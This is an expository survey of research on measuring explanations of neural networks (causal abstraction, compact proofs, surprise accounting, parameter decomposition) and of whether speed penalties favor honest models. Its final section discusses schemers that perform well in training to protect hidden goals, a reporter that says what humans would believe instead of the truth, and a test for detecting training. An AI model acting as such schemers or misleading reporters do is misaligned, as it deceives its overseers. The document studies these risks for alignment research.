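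Results about how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem don't settle individual cases either. Aaronson notes that perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take 10^60 steps, which is technically a constant because the board has a fixed size. For a particular device, one has to compare actual numbers of steps.

A more basic objection is that the test measures usefulness rather than whether a system runs the program. A chess computer slower than its owner would still run a chess program, but it might fail the test because it saves its owner no work. Block's lookup machine would pass easily, because access to its table greatly reduces the computation needed to hold a conversation. The test can show that a system contributes to the answer, but to learn how, we have to compare its internal steps with those of the program.

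### Matching a neural network to an algorithm

Researchers can make this comparison in neural networks, where they can read and change every internal value. *Causal abstraction* is a formal account of when the comparison succeeds. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose it as a precise version of the idea that a system implements a program by mirroring the program's causal structure.

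In a typical test task, the network receives four objects, and the correct answer is yes if the first pair and the last pair both match or both differ. One candidate algorithm computes a variable for each pair (same or different) and then compares the two variables. Suppose the input is circle, circle, star, star. Both pairs match, so the answer is yes. A second input starts with circle, square, so its first pair differs. If we replace the first variable in the original run with its value from the second run, the algorithm's answer changes to no. If the network uses this algorithm, replacing the corresponding part of its activity should change its answer in the same way. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such replacements after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

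A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that translates a layer's activity into new coordinates. They replace some of these coordinates with values from the other run, then translate back. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are. Every layer must retain enough information to identify the input and must have, for every possible output, some state that produces it. The network must also have enough neurons, in the right order, to accommodate the algorithm's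 variables.

Roughly, the map can recover the input from the layer's activity and compute the algorithm's variables by itself. After the replacement, the reverse translation can produce whatever activity makes the remaining layers output the required answer. As in the waterfall example, the map has to contain the solution. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training could find it.

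They tested this by training maps of different complexity. In a small network that had learned the task with pairs of objects, linear maps were much less accurate in the third layer than in earlier ones, while flexible non-linear maps were nearly perfect in every layer. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80 percent accuracy. But for an algorithm that just copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step, accuracy stayed around 50 percent with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the maps were still too small.

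The other main experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical input was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm uses a variable for the order of the names to choose the answer. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with non-linear maps, accuracy reached 100 percent even in untrained models. This result goes beyond the theorem because untrained models cannot solve the task.

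For the largest model, Sutter and colleagues repeated the test throughout training. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers was nearly perfect from the start, whereas maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

Under Aaronson's test, the eight-layer map's success is no evidence that the trained model uses the algorithm, because the map does equally well with an untrained model. A linear map's success is better evidence because it depends on whether the model has been trained. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so these maps may also be performing some of the computation.

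Another check is to test the map on new inputs. The non-linear map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data. We should expect this failure if the map memorized how the model represents particular names, because a map that had found a real variable for the order of the names should work for any names.

### Restricting the maps

Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which maps one allows. They argue that we should choose the maps based on what we want explanations to do, particularly generalize and predict. For the task with pairs of objects, earlier work found that a rotation is enough to reveal the algorithm in a trained network. But small networks trained to repeat sequences can store them in clearly non-linear ways, so we could miss real structure if we allowed only linear maps. As of August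 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no example of a non-linear causal variable in a large pretrained language model.

Other restrictions concern the size and location of what the map picks out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that cannot amplify a signal. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is, so one also has to assign each variable its own block, much as Chalmers assigns each component its own region.

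Linear maps can also create a false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a deliberately absurd rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the man is", "the woman are"). A model that knows English shouldn't use this rule, but it may represent the subject's gender in one direction of its activity and control the verb's number through another. A linear map can connect the two.

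A small example with invented numbers shows how. Let g be −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and let the model produce a plural verb when another number, n, is positive. All subjects are singular, so n = −1. The map keeps g and replaces n with v = n − 1.5g. For a masculine subject, v = 0.5. If we keep v, replace g with +1 from a feminine sentence, and translate back, we get n = v + 1.5g = 2, and the model produces a plural verb. The map introduced this connection between g and n, since the model never computes n from g.

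In the experiment, a map of this kind strongly influenced the verbs that a one-billion-parameter Pythia model produced. The map was a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates, so it was barely more flexible than a rotation. Sutter and colleagues also prove that rotations alone can produce such false matches, though under stricter conditions. Rotations never amplify anything, so forbidding amplification doesn't fully solve the problem. Charging for the translation's running time doesn't help either, because a misleading linear map takes no more multiplications than a correct one.

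The same method produced a more plausible false match in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy. One hypothesis was that the model has a variable for carrying the one. In 27 + 64 = 91, for example, switching that variable off should change the answer to 81. The variable had not turned up with rotations, but the slightly more flexible map produced two directions that seemed to contain it. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, and the other, independent direction changed the answer by ten.

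Sutter and colleagues removed both of these directions to check whether the model uses them to add. Accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing two random directions left it at 99.12 percent on average. The small drop is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the first two directions to add, but not proof, because other parts of the model might have compensated.

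## Explaining a neural network: the cost of stating, running and checking

Causal abstraction tests whether a network follows an algorithm that somebody has already proposed. It doesn't measure how much of the network the algorithm explains, or how much work the explanation takes to use. Two explanations are always available without any research. One is the network's weights, the numbers set during training, which reproduce the behavior exactly. The other is a table of the network's outputs on every possible input.

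Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied transformers small enough to compare a full table of answers with the network's weights. Each transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest, a task called Max-of-K, with K = 4. There are 64^4 = 2^24 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a table of the answers takes about 100 million bits. The network's 8,320 weights take 266,240 bits at 32 bits each. The weights may compress further, since Shaw and colleagues point out that a network's true complexity can be much smaller than its number of weights suggests.

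Judging explanations by length therefore rules out the table but not the weights. A program that returns the largest of four numbers is even shorter, but it describes the task rather than the network, which gets about one input in 1,250 wrong.

Although each weight has the same direct effect in every context, the weights are hard to read like a program. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* attributes this difficulty to single neurons contributing to different computations in different contexts. Somebody who has all the weights can run the network and still not know how it finds the largest number.

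### Charging for the check

Gross and colleagues turn an explanation of a network into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some number b. A program calculates b from the weights, and a mathematical argument shows that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so they measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A good explanation allows a short proof whose b is close to the true accuracy.

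The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and counts the correct answers, so it is the proof equivalent of the lookup table. Its bound is exact, but it takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations. An explanation that gives only the weights leads to the same proof, because someone who doesn't know how the weights work can only run the network. At the other extreme, a proof that the accuracy is at least zero takes no computation.

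To find something in between, the researchers worked out how the networks solve the task. A transformer's *attention* determines how much each input number contributes to the output. In these networks, raising a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, and the network then copies each number in proportion to its attention. If the input is 41, 41, 41, 42, the 42 gets 3.4/(3 + 3.4) of the attention, or 53 percent, which is just enough to outweigh the three 41s. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, and all four numbers are that small in only about one input in 7,000.

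The network's architecture alone allows a proof that takes much less computation. An input is pure if it contains at most three different numbers (the largest, the one in the last position and one other), and mixed otherwise. Gross and colleagues prove, roughly, that the network is right on a mixed input if it is right on every pure input that can be made from it while keeping its largest and last numbers. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.

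Proofs that require even less computation use the network's mechanism. Since attention depends mainly on a number's size, a proof can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the whole group. The table gives averages over 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.31% | 2^14 |
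| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |

The last column counts the numbers one would still have to measure to know the network's behavior, assuming the proof describes the network's structure correctly. For brute force, that is one score for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 2^24 inputs.

A proof can lose accuracy unnecessarily when it minimizes terms separately. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that both depend on y. At y = 0 both terms are 0, and at y = 10 they are 10 and −10, so the sum is 0 in both cases. A proof that minimizes each term separately gets −10, because it uses y = 0 for the first term and y = 10 for the second. The averaging trick moves the second term's average for each y into the first term before minimizing, which gives the correct bound of 0.

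Many small errors cause the same problem on a larger scale. If 1,000 errors of 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof that assumes nothing about the signs must allow for 10. In these networks, the main pattern in the attention is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring the rest does little harm. But the attention calculation multiplies several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. In another case, a crude error bound for a path that contributes almost nothing to the answers reduced the guarantee to only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

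They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. A charge for checking therefore rules out both the table and the bare weights, but it may also rule out a correct account of the mechanism if the rest of the network is too messy to bound.

Later proofs cover other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) proves how one layer of a network that adds numbers carries out a kind of numerical integration, which earlier explanations had left unexplained. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that learned the multiplication rules of mathematical groups. To find the accuracy an explanation guarantees, it builds an idealized network from the explanation and counts the inputs on which that network favors the right answer by more than its greatest possible difference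 from the real network. In one example, the guaranteed accuracy is 100 percent for one explanation and 0 for its rival.

Larger networks remain difficult. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main bottleneck is that these proofs must be written by hand, and explores whether a learned dictionary of a network's features could be a starting point. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about one input to guarantees for a range of nearby inputs. Its bounds loosen as the model's dimension grows, with a gap of 30.2 percentage points in one layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

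### Charging for what remains surprising

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, thinks provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks because a proof has to cover every way the network's parts might interact, including interactions that don't matter (*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, 2024). Proving that something has no structure is also hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives exactly that estimate. Gross and colleagues also suggest that typical-case estimates might replace worst-case bounds.

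ARC's alternative is a *heuristic explanation*, which makes a best guess by assuming there is no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out. For the 1,000 random errors, it would estimate a total of about 0.3. Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the Max-of-K network that roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds are.

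To score such explanations, ARC uses *surprise accounting*:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are in bits. The first counts the coincidences noted in the explanation, so a pattern with a one in eight chance of arising at random adds 3 bits. The second measures how unlikely the behavior remains given the explanation, so an outcome of probability p adds log2(1/p) bits.

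ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The top and bottom halves each combine these inputs using seven AND or OR gates, and one last gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

Without an explanation, each output is like a coin flip, so the 256 outputs take 256 bits to describe. An explanation can first state that the last gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit because the gate could have been an AND. An OR of two random values is true three quarters of the time, so 256 × log2(4/3) = 106.25 bits remain.

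At the circuit's inputs, one half has a NOT gate exactly where the other has none, while further along the two halves have NOT gates in the same places. Stating this pattern for all 15 pairs of places takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which lowers the chance that both are false from 25 percent to about 21.9 percent.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Specifying these seven pairs takes 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, the bottom half is then the negation of the top half, and either a statement or its negation must be true.

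| What somebody has noticed | Explanation | Still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the complete explanation depends on it. A search that keeps only clear improvements could easily miss the pattern.

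The answer would be different under Kolmogorov complexity, because the shortest program for this behavior just prints TRUE 256 times. In surprise accounting, the circuit is given, and the explanation has to show why it behaves this way. Offering a network's weights as the explanation therefore adds no bits to the total, but it removes no surprise. Stating a table of outputs takes as many bits as the table explains. The table can still be the best explanation if a network has memorized unrelated facts, and ARC accepts it as good enough when no other explanation has a lower total.

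This sum has no separate term for computation, but computation affects what counts as surprising. The weights determine every output, so no output would surprise an observer with unlimited computing power. The 256 bits for the unexplained circuit count one bit for each case that somebody would have to run, while the final step of logic adds no bits. There must be some limit on how much calculation an explanation may use without adding bits, and the example doesn't set one. ARC seems to assume such a limit when it says that we can't expect to do better than treating the output of a cryptographic hash function as random. Epiplexity likewise counts pseudorandom data as noise.

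One objection is that a heuristic explanation can always turn out wrong once somebody notices more structure. ARC's answer is to search thoroughly and to compare the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behavior. In the example, ARC chose one half of the circuit at random and made the other its negation, so there should be no more structure to find. For a trained network, the comparison has to include the training. ARC expects to develop the explanation alongside the training, adjusting the explanation's parameters to reduce the total surprise. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* names finding sufficiently specific explanations as the main technical risk.

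The score may also need to change for rare failures. In the forum discussion of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC says it is considering other objectives for events too rare to find by sampling. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, a summary of this research, describes the current goal as estimates that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling, usually with less computation. This goal makes running time an explicit part of the comparison. If a network fails on one input in a billion, sampling takes about a billion runs to find one failure, and an explanation has to give an equally good estimate with less computation.

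### Charging for the parts in use

A network probably uses only a fraction of its machinery on any one input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore split a network's weights into *components* that add up to the original weights, and charge only for the components that matter on a given input. For an input x, the description length is

L(x) = Σ (log2 C + α × r_c), summed over the components c that matter on x

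Here C is the number of components, so naming one takes log2 C bits. The *rank* r_c is the number of simple pieces that make up component c, and α is the penalty per piece. Each piece is a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. Applying a rank-one piece of a 768-by-768 matrix takes about 1,536 multiplications, so the number of pieces in use also roughly measures the computation needed to run the explanation.

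The price α determines which pieces belong together. Suppose piece A matters on some inputs, and piece B matters on a fraction q of those and nowhere else. On the inputs where A matters, two separate components cost (1 + q)(log2 C + α) on average, and a single combined one costs log2 C + 2α. Combining them is cheaper if

q > α / (α + log2 C)

With 1,024 components and an α of 16, the threshold is 16/26, or about 62 percent. With an α of zero, everything merges into one component, which is the original network. The penalty for rank therefore rules out the weights as their own explanation.

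A lookup table can still get a very low score, because L(x) leaves out the list of components, which we state only once. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a decomposition with a separate component for every training input. Each component gives the right output on its own input, and one leftover component makes the total equal the original weights. Only one component matters on any input, and naming one out of a billion takes about 30 bits, but none of the components reflects how the network works.

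To exclude the lookup table, the method also requires that removing any combination of the components that supposedly don't matter on an input, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. The lookup table fails this test because restoring a random half of the other components would interfere with the one that gives the answer.

More common methods describe a network's activations, the intermediate values it computes, using a few entries from a learned dictionary. A larger dictionary can keep splitting entries into finer ones, even where the network makes no such distinction. Braun and colleagues argue that their method avoids this because its components must add up to the network's weights. If a layer applies one linear map to all its inputs, extra components can't shorten the description.

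The method was tested on toy networks with known mechanisms. One stores 40 features in only 10 dimensions. The components matched the directions of the true weight vectors almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, but were about 6.5 percent too small. Standard matrix factorization could have found at most 10 components. Another network computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The method found a component for each function, although some components also contained part of a second function. The results were less clean when the neurons were spread over two layers.

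In this version, each component takes as much memory as the entire network, and the method works only with carefully chosen settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) instead splits each matrix into rank-one pieces, which can be grouped into components later. Small trained networks predict how important each piece is on a given input, as a number g from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1, and training penalizes any change in the output. This recovered the mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones on which the original method had failed.

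The 2026 version adds an adversary that looks for the most damaging choice of these numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 matter at each position in a text. The full matrices have a combined rank of up to 18,432, about 90 times the number of pieces the explanation uses at each position. They also changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing a single piece by hand.

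The explanation is approximate. The original model's average prediction loss is 2.71, and using only the pieces that matter raises it to 2.94, a level the original reached after about 12 percent of its training. The adversary, which searches for harmful removals among the supposedly unimportant pieces, does more damage. The KL divergence from the original output is 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320.

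Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement. Each circuit that the network isn't using adds a little noise, which mostly cancels out. But an adversary can remove only the circuits whose noise is negative, so that the remaining noise adds up, much like the worst-case errors in compact proofs. They propose testing only removals that people might realistically make, such as deleting everything the model uses for biology. This seems reasonable for editing a model, but it doesn't show that explanations of single inputs combine into an explanation of the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness that would take, and expect that their method could become substantially more robust.

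Rank is also an imperfect measure of simplicity, since one rank-one piece can serve two unrelated purposes. The 2026 method therefore adds a penalty that is larger for one piece that matters half the time than for two pieces that each matter a quarter of the time. A more basic limitation is that a short list of active weights may still perform a complicated calculation. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the list's length as a proxy for the computation's complexity, which they have no general way to measure.

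The forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as more or less ready for larger models. A commenter doubts that transformers are sparse enough for it, but adds that small ones might still have sparse explanations because the world they model probably does. The computation required is another obstacle. To reduce it, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, by Vigouroux and Sharkey, decomposes only the parts that process chosen inputs and puts everything else into one catch-all component. For all other inputs, the explanation is still a block of unexplained weights.

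### Who has to use the explanation

A computer can check a compact proof without understanding the network, which is useful to someone who wants a guarantee but doesn't trust whoever wrote the explanation. Finding the proof takes understanding, but the score doesn't count that work. Gross and colleagues created 102 proof strategies for their task and concede that these led to no qualitatively new insights, although one can learn some facts about the network from them. For example, if replacing part of the calculation with its average hardly affects the bound, that part can't depend much on the input.

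Surprise accounting assumes an observer who already has the weights, can calculate probabilities from a stated pattern, and will accept a best guess. This observer can use an explanation that cannot be proved, but has to keep looking for structure that would overturn it.

Parameter decomposition is meant for people who study a model's behavior one input at a time. When grouping pieces into components, Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reader. A reader who studies a whole dataset already has the list of components, so an explanation only has to name the components in use, which takes log2 C bits each. A reader who sees just one input also needs the matrices themselves, which the charge for rank accounts for. A higher α gives more weight to the reader of a single input.

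Neither reader can easily tell which pieces matter on a new input. In the 2026 method, a separate transformer predicts which ones do. Its published dimensions imply about 400 million weights in its main layers, six times as many as in the whole model it helps to explain, and the description length doesn't include them. A network this large could encode part of the answer in its choice of pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues report that if they train it to reproduce the model's output from only the pieces it selects, the output matches almost perfectly, but the explanation captures no more of the original computation. To prevent this, they restore random and adversarial combinations of the other pieces during training, which should disrupt any answer that depends on leaving them out.

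## Choosing between trained models: whether a speed penalty favors the honest one

Researchers can also penalize computation during training to influence which network it produces. Many programs fit the same training data, and some would behave badly on new inputs. AI safety researchers have asked whether a penalty on running time would make training produce an honest program rather than a misleading one. They often call any such penalty a speed prior, whether or not it has the form of S_Fast or S_Kt.

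### Reporting what a model knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from ARC, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A *predictor* forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out the actions whose forecast looks best to people. Some of these actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to take the tampering into account to forecast the footage correctly, so information about the tampering is somewhere inside it. To extract that information, the researchers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

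People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, and two different reporters give the same answers in those cases. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human concepts. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the forecast footage would believe and reports that. If a robber undetectably tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is there.

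The simulator is the degenerate explanation if the answers are supposed to be about the vault. But it explains the training labels more accurately than the translator does, because people produced those labels by watching footage. If they made mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better.

A penalty on length favors the simulator if the predictor's concepts are different enough from ours. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, but its length depends only on the person. The translator only needs to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables, and these definitions get longer as the predictor's concepts get further from ours. If the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms or fields, even a rule for counting the people in a room could be very long.

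Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing computation time. The simulator has to do a lot of inference in its model of a person to answer a single question. The translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, and this saving may grow as predictors get larger.

To see what the speed penalty has to achieve, suppose each reporter's score is its length plus a fixed penalty for each step. Suppose also that a third reporter just stores the answers to all the training questions.

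| Reporter | Length in bits | Steps per answer | Wins if one step costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 100 million | 1 billion | less than 0.2 bits |
| Direct translator | 300 million | 10 million | 0.2 to about 10,000 bits |
| Stored answers | 100 billion | 100 | more than about 10,000 bits |

A logarithmic penalty like the one in Kt would not help, because being a hundred times slower adds only 6.6 bits to the simulator's score. A penalty per step favors the translator over a wide range of penalty sizes, but this range can disappear. In ARC's counterexample, the training questions require only easy inference, so the simulator's running time stays the same however large the predictor gets. If the predictor has 10^13 variables and the translator must read even one in 10,000 of them, the translator needs a billion steps. It is then longer than the simulator and no faster, so no per-step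 penalty can favor it.

Harder questions might restore the simulator's disadvantage, but the translator might also be unable to answer them. If a question depends on the content of an encrypted message, for example, the predictor can't decrypt it either. The training set would need questions that the predictor has already worked out and that the simulator can only answer slowly. These may be hard to find, since people have to supply the correct answers, and the simulator only has to do what those people did. Christiano and colleagues still found this counterexample more hopeful than their earlier ones, and left open whether a clever dataset could get around it.

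"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing the reporter for the part of the predictor's computation it relies on. The simulator needs the finished footage, which the predictor computes last, while the translator can stop as soon as the predictor has worked out what happens to the diamond. But the predictor can sometimes work out what people will believe before it works out what is true. Once a robber has tampered perfectly with the camera, it is certain that nobody will notice a theft, even if the robber has not yet decided whether to steal anything. A reporter penalized for relying on later computation could answer at that point that the diamond is safe.

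Another proposal compares a reporter's answers across many inputs, since a simulator might describe tampering in one case and miss it in a nearly identical one. A misleading reporter would then have to keep its answers consistent, which could take longer than answering honestly. But the time needed to look consistent to people also depends mainly on those people, so for a large enough predictor it may again be less than the time needed for translation.

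A reporter can use the predictor's internal state and still be dishonest. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that treats that state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the footage. When the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator, this reporter is too.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, is more skeptical than ARC was. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), he points out that a strong enough penalty on time selects a lookup table, so the score must also penalize length, and the translator can then lose because it is too long. Hubinger had found many extra penalties that help the translator, but none that worked without a length penalty. This objection is decisive if the translator can be arbitrarily long, the worst case ARC set out to handle. It matters less for predictors whose concepts are reasonably close to ours.

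### Does deception take extra time?

The other proposal concerns models that behave well in training to protect a goal their developers did not intend. Carlsmith (2023) calls them schemers in *Scheming AIs*. Such a model understands its situation well enough to infer that training would change its goal if it performed badly, so it performs well until it can pursue the goal safely.

A preference for short programs may favor schemers. Carlsmith notes that Hubinger measures an algorithm's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write it down. A powerful planning program with a very simple goal can be short by that measure, because it can work out everything else by planning, including the decision to do well in training. Hubinger argues in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the shortest program for a complex enough task is unlikely to be aligned, because most simple goals are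 not the intended one.

A speed penalty, by contrast, seems to favor the honest model. An honest model starts directly on the task, while a schemer first has to work out that it should do the task and what doing it well would involve. The schemer also has to check whether it is still in training.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) makes this argument more precise by comparing three programs that share the same planning code.

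| Program | What it stores besides the planner | What it computes in each task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | a good stand-in for the training objective | how to do the task |
| Simple deceptive | a very short goal of its own | why it should do well, what the training objective is, how to do the task |
| Fast deceptive | the training objective, its own goal and a test for being in training | the test, how to do the task |

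The fast deceptive program might test whether it is in training by looking for the factors of RSA-2048, a number so hard to factor that the program's developers could not fake the answer. This program is longer and slower than the honest one because it contains everything the honest one does, plus the test and a second goal.

The simple deceptive program can be shorter than the honest one because it doesn't store the training objective. It can be favored only if storing the objective adds more to the penalty than rediscovering it in every task. Suppose storing it takes 1,000 extra bits, rediscovering it takes a million steps, and the task itself takes a billion. If the penalty is length plus time, the honest program is favored unless one bit counts for more than 1,000 steps. If the penalty is Kt, the extra million steps add less than 0.002 bits, so the deceptive program is favored by almost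 1,000 bits.

The post suggests that storing a fact usually takes less computation than rediscovering it, since a search has to consider several wrong candidates. It also cites chess programs, where a few years of better heuristics can match an exponential increase in computation, so stored knowledge can replace much of the search in chess. But the relevant fact here may be easy to rediscover, especially for a capable model that can read its instructions.

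The post proposes training a network that can run several times on its own output before it acts. Developers would begin with few runs and add more only until the network performs well. If a deceptive program can do the task within some number of runs, an honest one can too, so the honest one should appear first. This works only if the increases are small. As with K^t, time below the limit is not penalized, so an increase large enough to allow both programs would again select the shorter one. A limit based on the hardest tasks also leaves spare time on the easy ones, and a deceptive program could use that time without penalty. Penalizing average time would avoid this.

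The post describes three further limits. A model with memory between tasks could work out its strategy once and reuse it. Training might also give the model an unintended goal before it understands its situation, and the model might later protect that goal. Finally, the honest program's goal fits the training tasks but may be wrong elsewhere.

Carlsmith tries to estimate how much extra computation a schemer needs and how many parameters its simpler goal saves. He imagines a network that performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If a schemer needs ten steps to decide to do well in training, it uses about 0.1 percent of the available computation. In a model with a trillion parameters, he assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001 percent. Carlsmith thinks the simpler goal is unlikely to make up for the extra steps,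 because saving a given share of the parameters would have to matter 1,000 times as much as saving the same share of the computation.

Deciding to do well in training may be the smallest part of a schemer's extra computation. It also has to keep checking whether it could misbehave without being caught, while developers may be setting traps for it. If it sabotages its work during training, it has to hide that too. Carlsmith adds that a schemer could save time by storing the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time. But the stored conclusion would also take up parameters, and training might then keep it and discard the goal that led to it.

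He calls the estimate initial and hazy. The ten steps could run in parallel with useful work, and both penalties are so small that other factors, such as when developers stop training, could easily outweigh them. The argument therefore works only if training puts enough pressure on the model for a difference of 0.1 percent to matter.

### What the fastest program leaves out

A penalty on running time alone favors programs that skip any computation the training data didn't require. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger gives the example of spheres bouncing in a box. Suppose there are 1,000 spheres, and in training each one collides only with its ten nearest neighbors. A general program checks all 499,500 pairs for collisions, while a fast one checks about 5,000. The fast program is right on every training example but fails once the spheres mix. A penalty on program length favors the general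 program here, because restricting the checks to neighbors takes extra code. Training data with more mixing would also help, since the fast program would no longer fit the data.

Hubinger sees some promise in penalizing circuit size, the number of gates, which rules out large lookup tables without anyone having to choose how to weigh bits against steps. But the weighting that circuit size implies may not favor honesty. In 2022, Hubinger had no strong reason to think it did or didn't.

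He had already described how the smallest circuit for a task could be deceptive. If a model has to solve many different tasks, it may need fewer gates to learn a solution to each one than to store all the solutions. For example, if each stored solution takes 100,000 gates and a learning algorithm takes a billion, the learning algorithm is smaller once there are more than 10,000 tasks. But the fastest way to find a solution is to take the easiest one to find, which may be a short program rather than a fast one. The speed penalty on the circuit therefore doesn't carry over to the programs it finds. If short programs tend to be deceptive, the circuit may find a deceptive one and run it.

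The formal argument in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* has three steps:

1. Assume that the smallest circuit that performs well on some set of tasks searches for a policy and then runs it, and that on at least one task this policy is deceptive.
2. Combine the tasks into one larger task, which begins by picking one of the originals at random.
3. A circuit performs well on the larger task exactly when it performs well on average across the originals. The smallest circuit is therefore the same in both cases, so there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

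A commenter notes that the proof uses no property of deception and never uses the assumption about search. The proof shows that a deceptive smallest circuit for a set of tasks gives a deceptive smallest circuit for one task, and the converse is trivial. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on the assumption in the first step.

Another commenter doubts that assumption, arguing that the fastest program should do no unnecessary computation and so should contain a policy rather than search for one. We use machine learning to get image classifiers because we can't write good ones directly, but a directly written one would be faster. Hubinger replies that there can be too many tasks to store a solution for each. For example, he doubts that anything could beat a search method such as gradient descent at finding the minimum of any convex function (one shaped like a bowl). The commenter accepts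 that a lookup table would fail in such cases, but still expects a combination of good heuristics to beat learning from scratch. The argument shows that a small circuit isn't guaranteed to be honest, but leaves open how often the smallest circuit would be deceptive.

Training cannot reliably find the smallest circuit. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* points out that a fast method for finding the smallest circuit for every task would rule out one-way functions, which much of cryptography depends on. A practical speed penalty will therefore at best favor programs that are fairly small or fast, and the difference between an honest program and a deceptive one might be too small to affect which one it favors.

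In a 2024 forum discussion, Hubinger wrote that he had once thought a preference for small circuits might rule out deceptive models, but no longer did. He expected to learn more from experiments than from theory.

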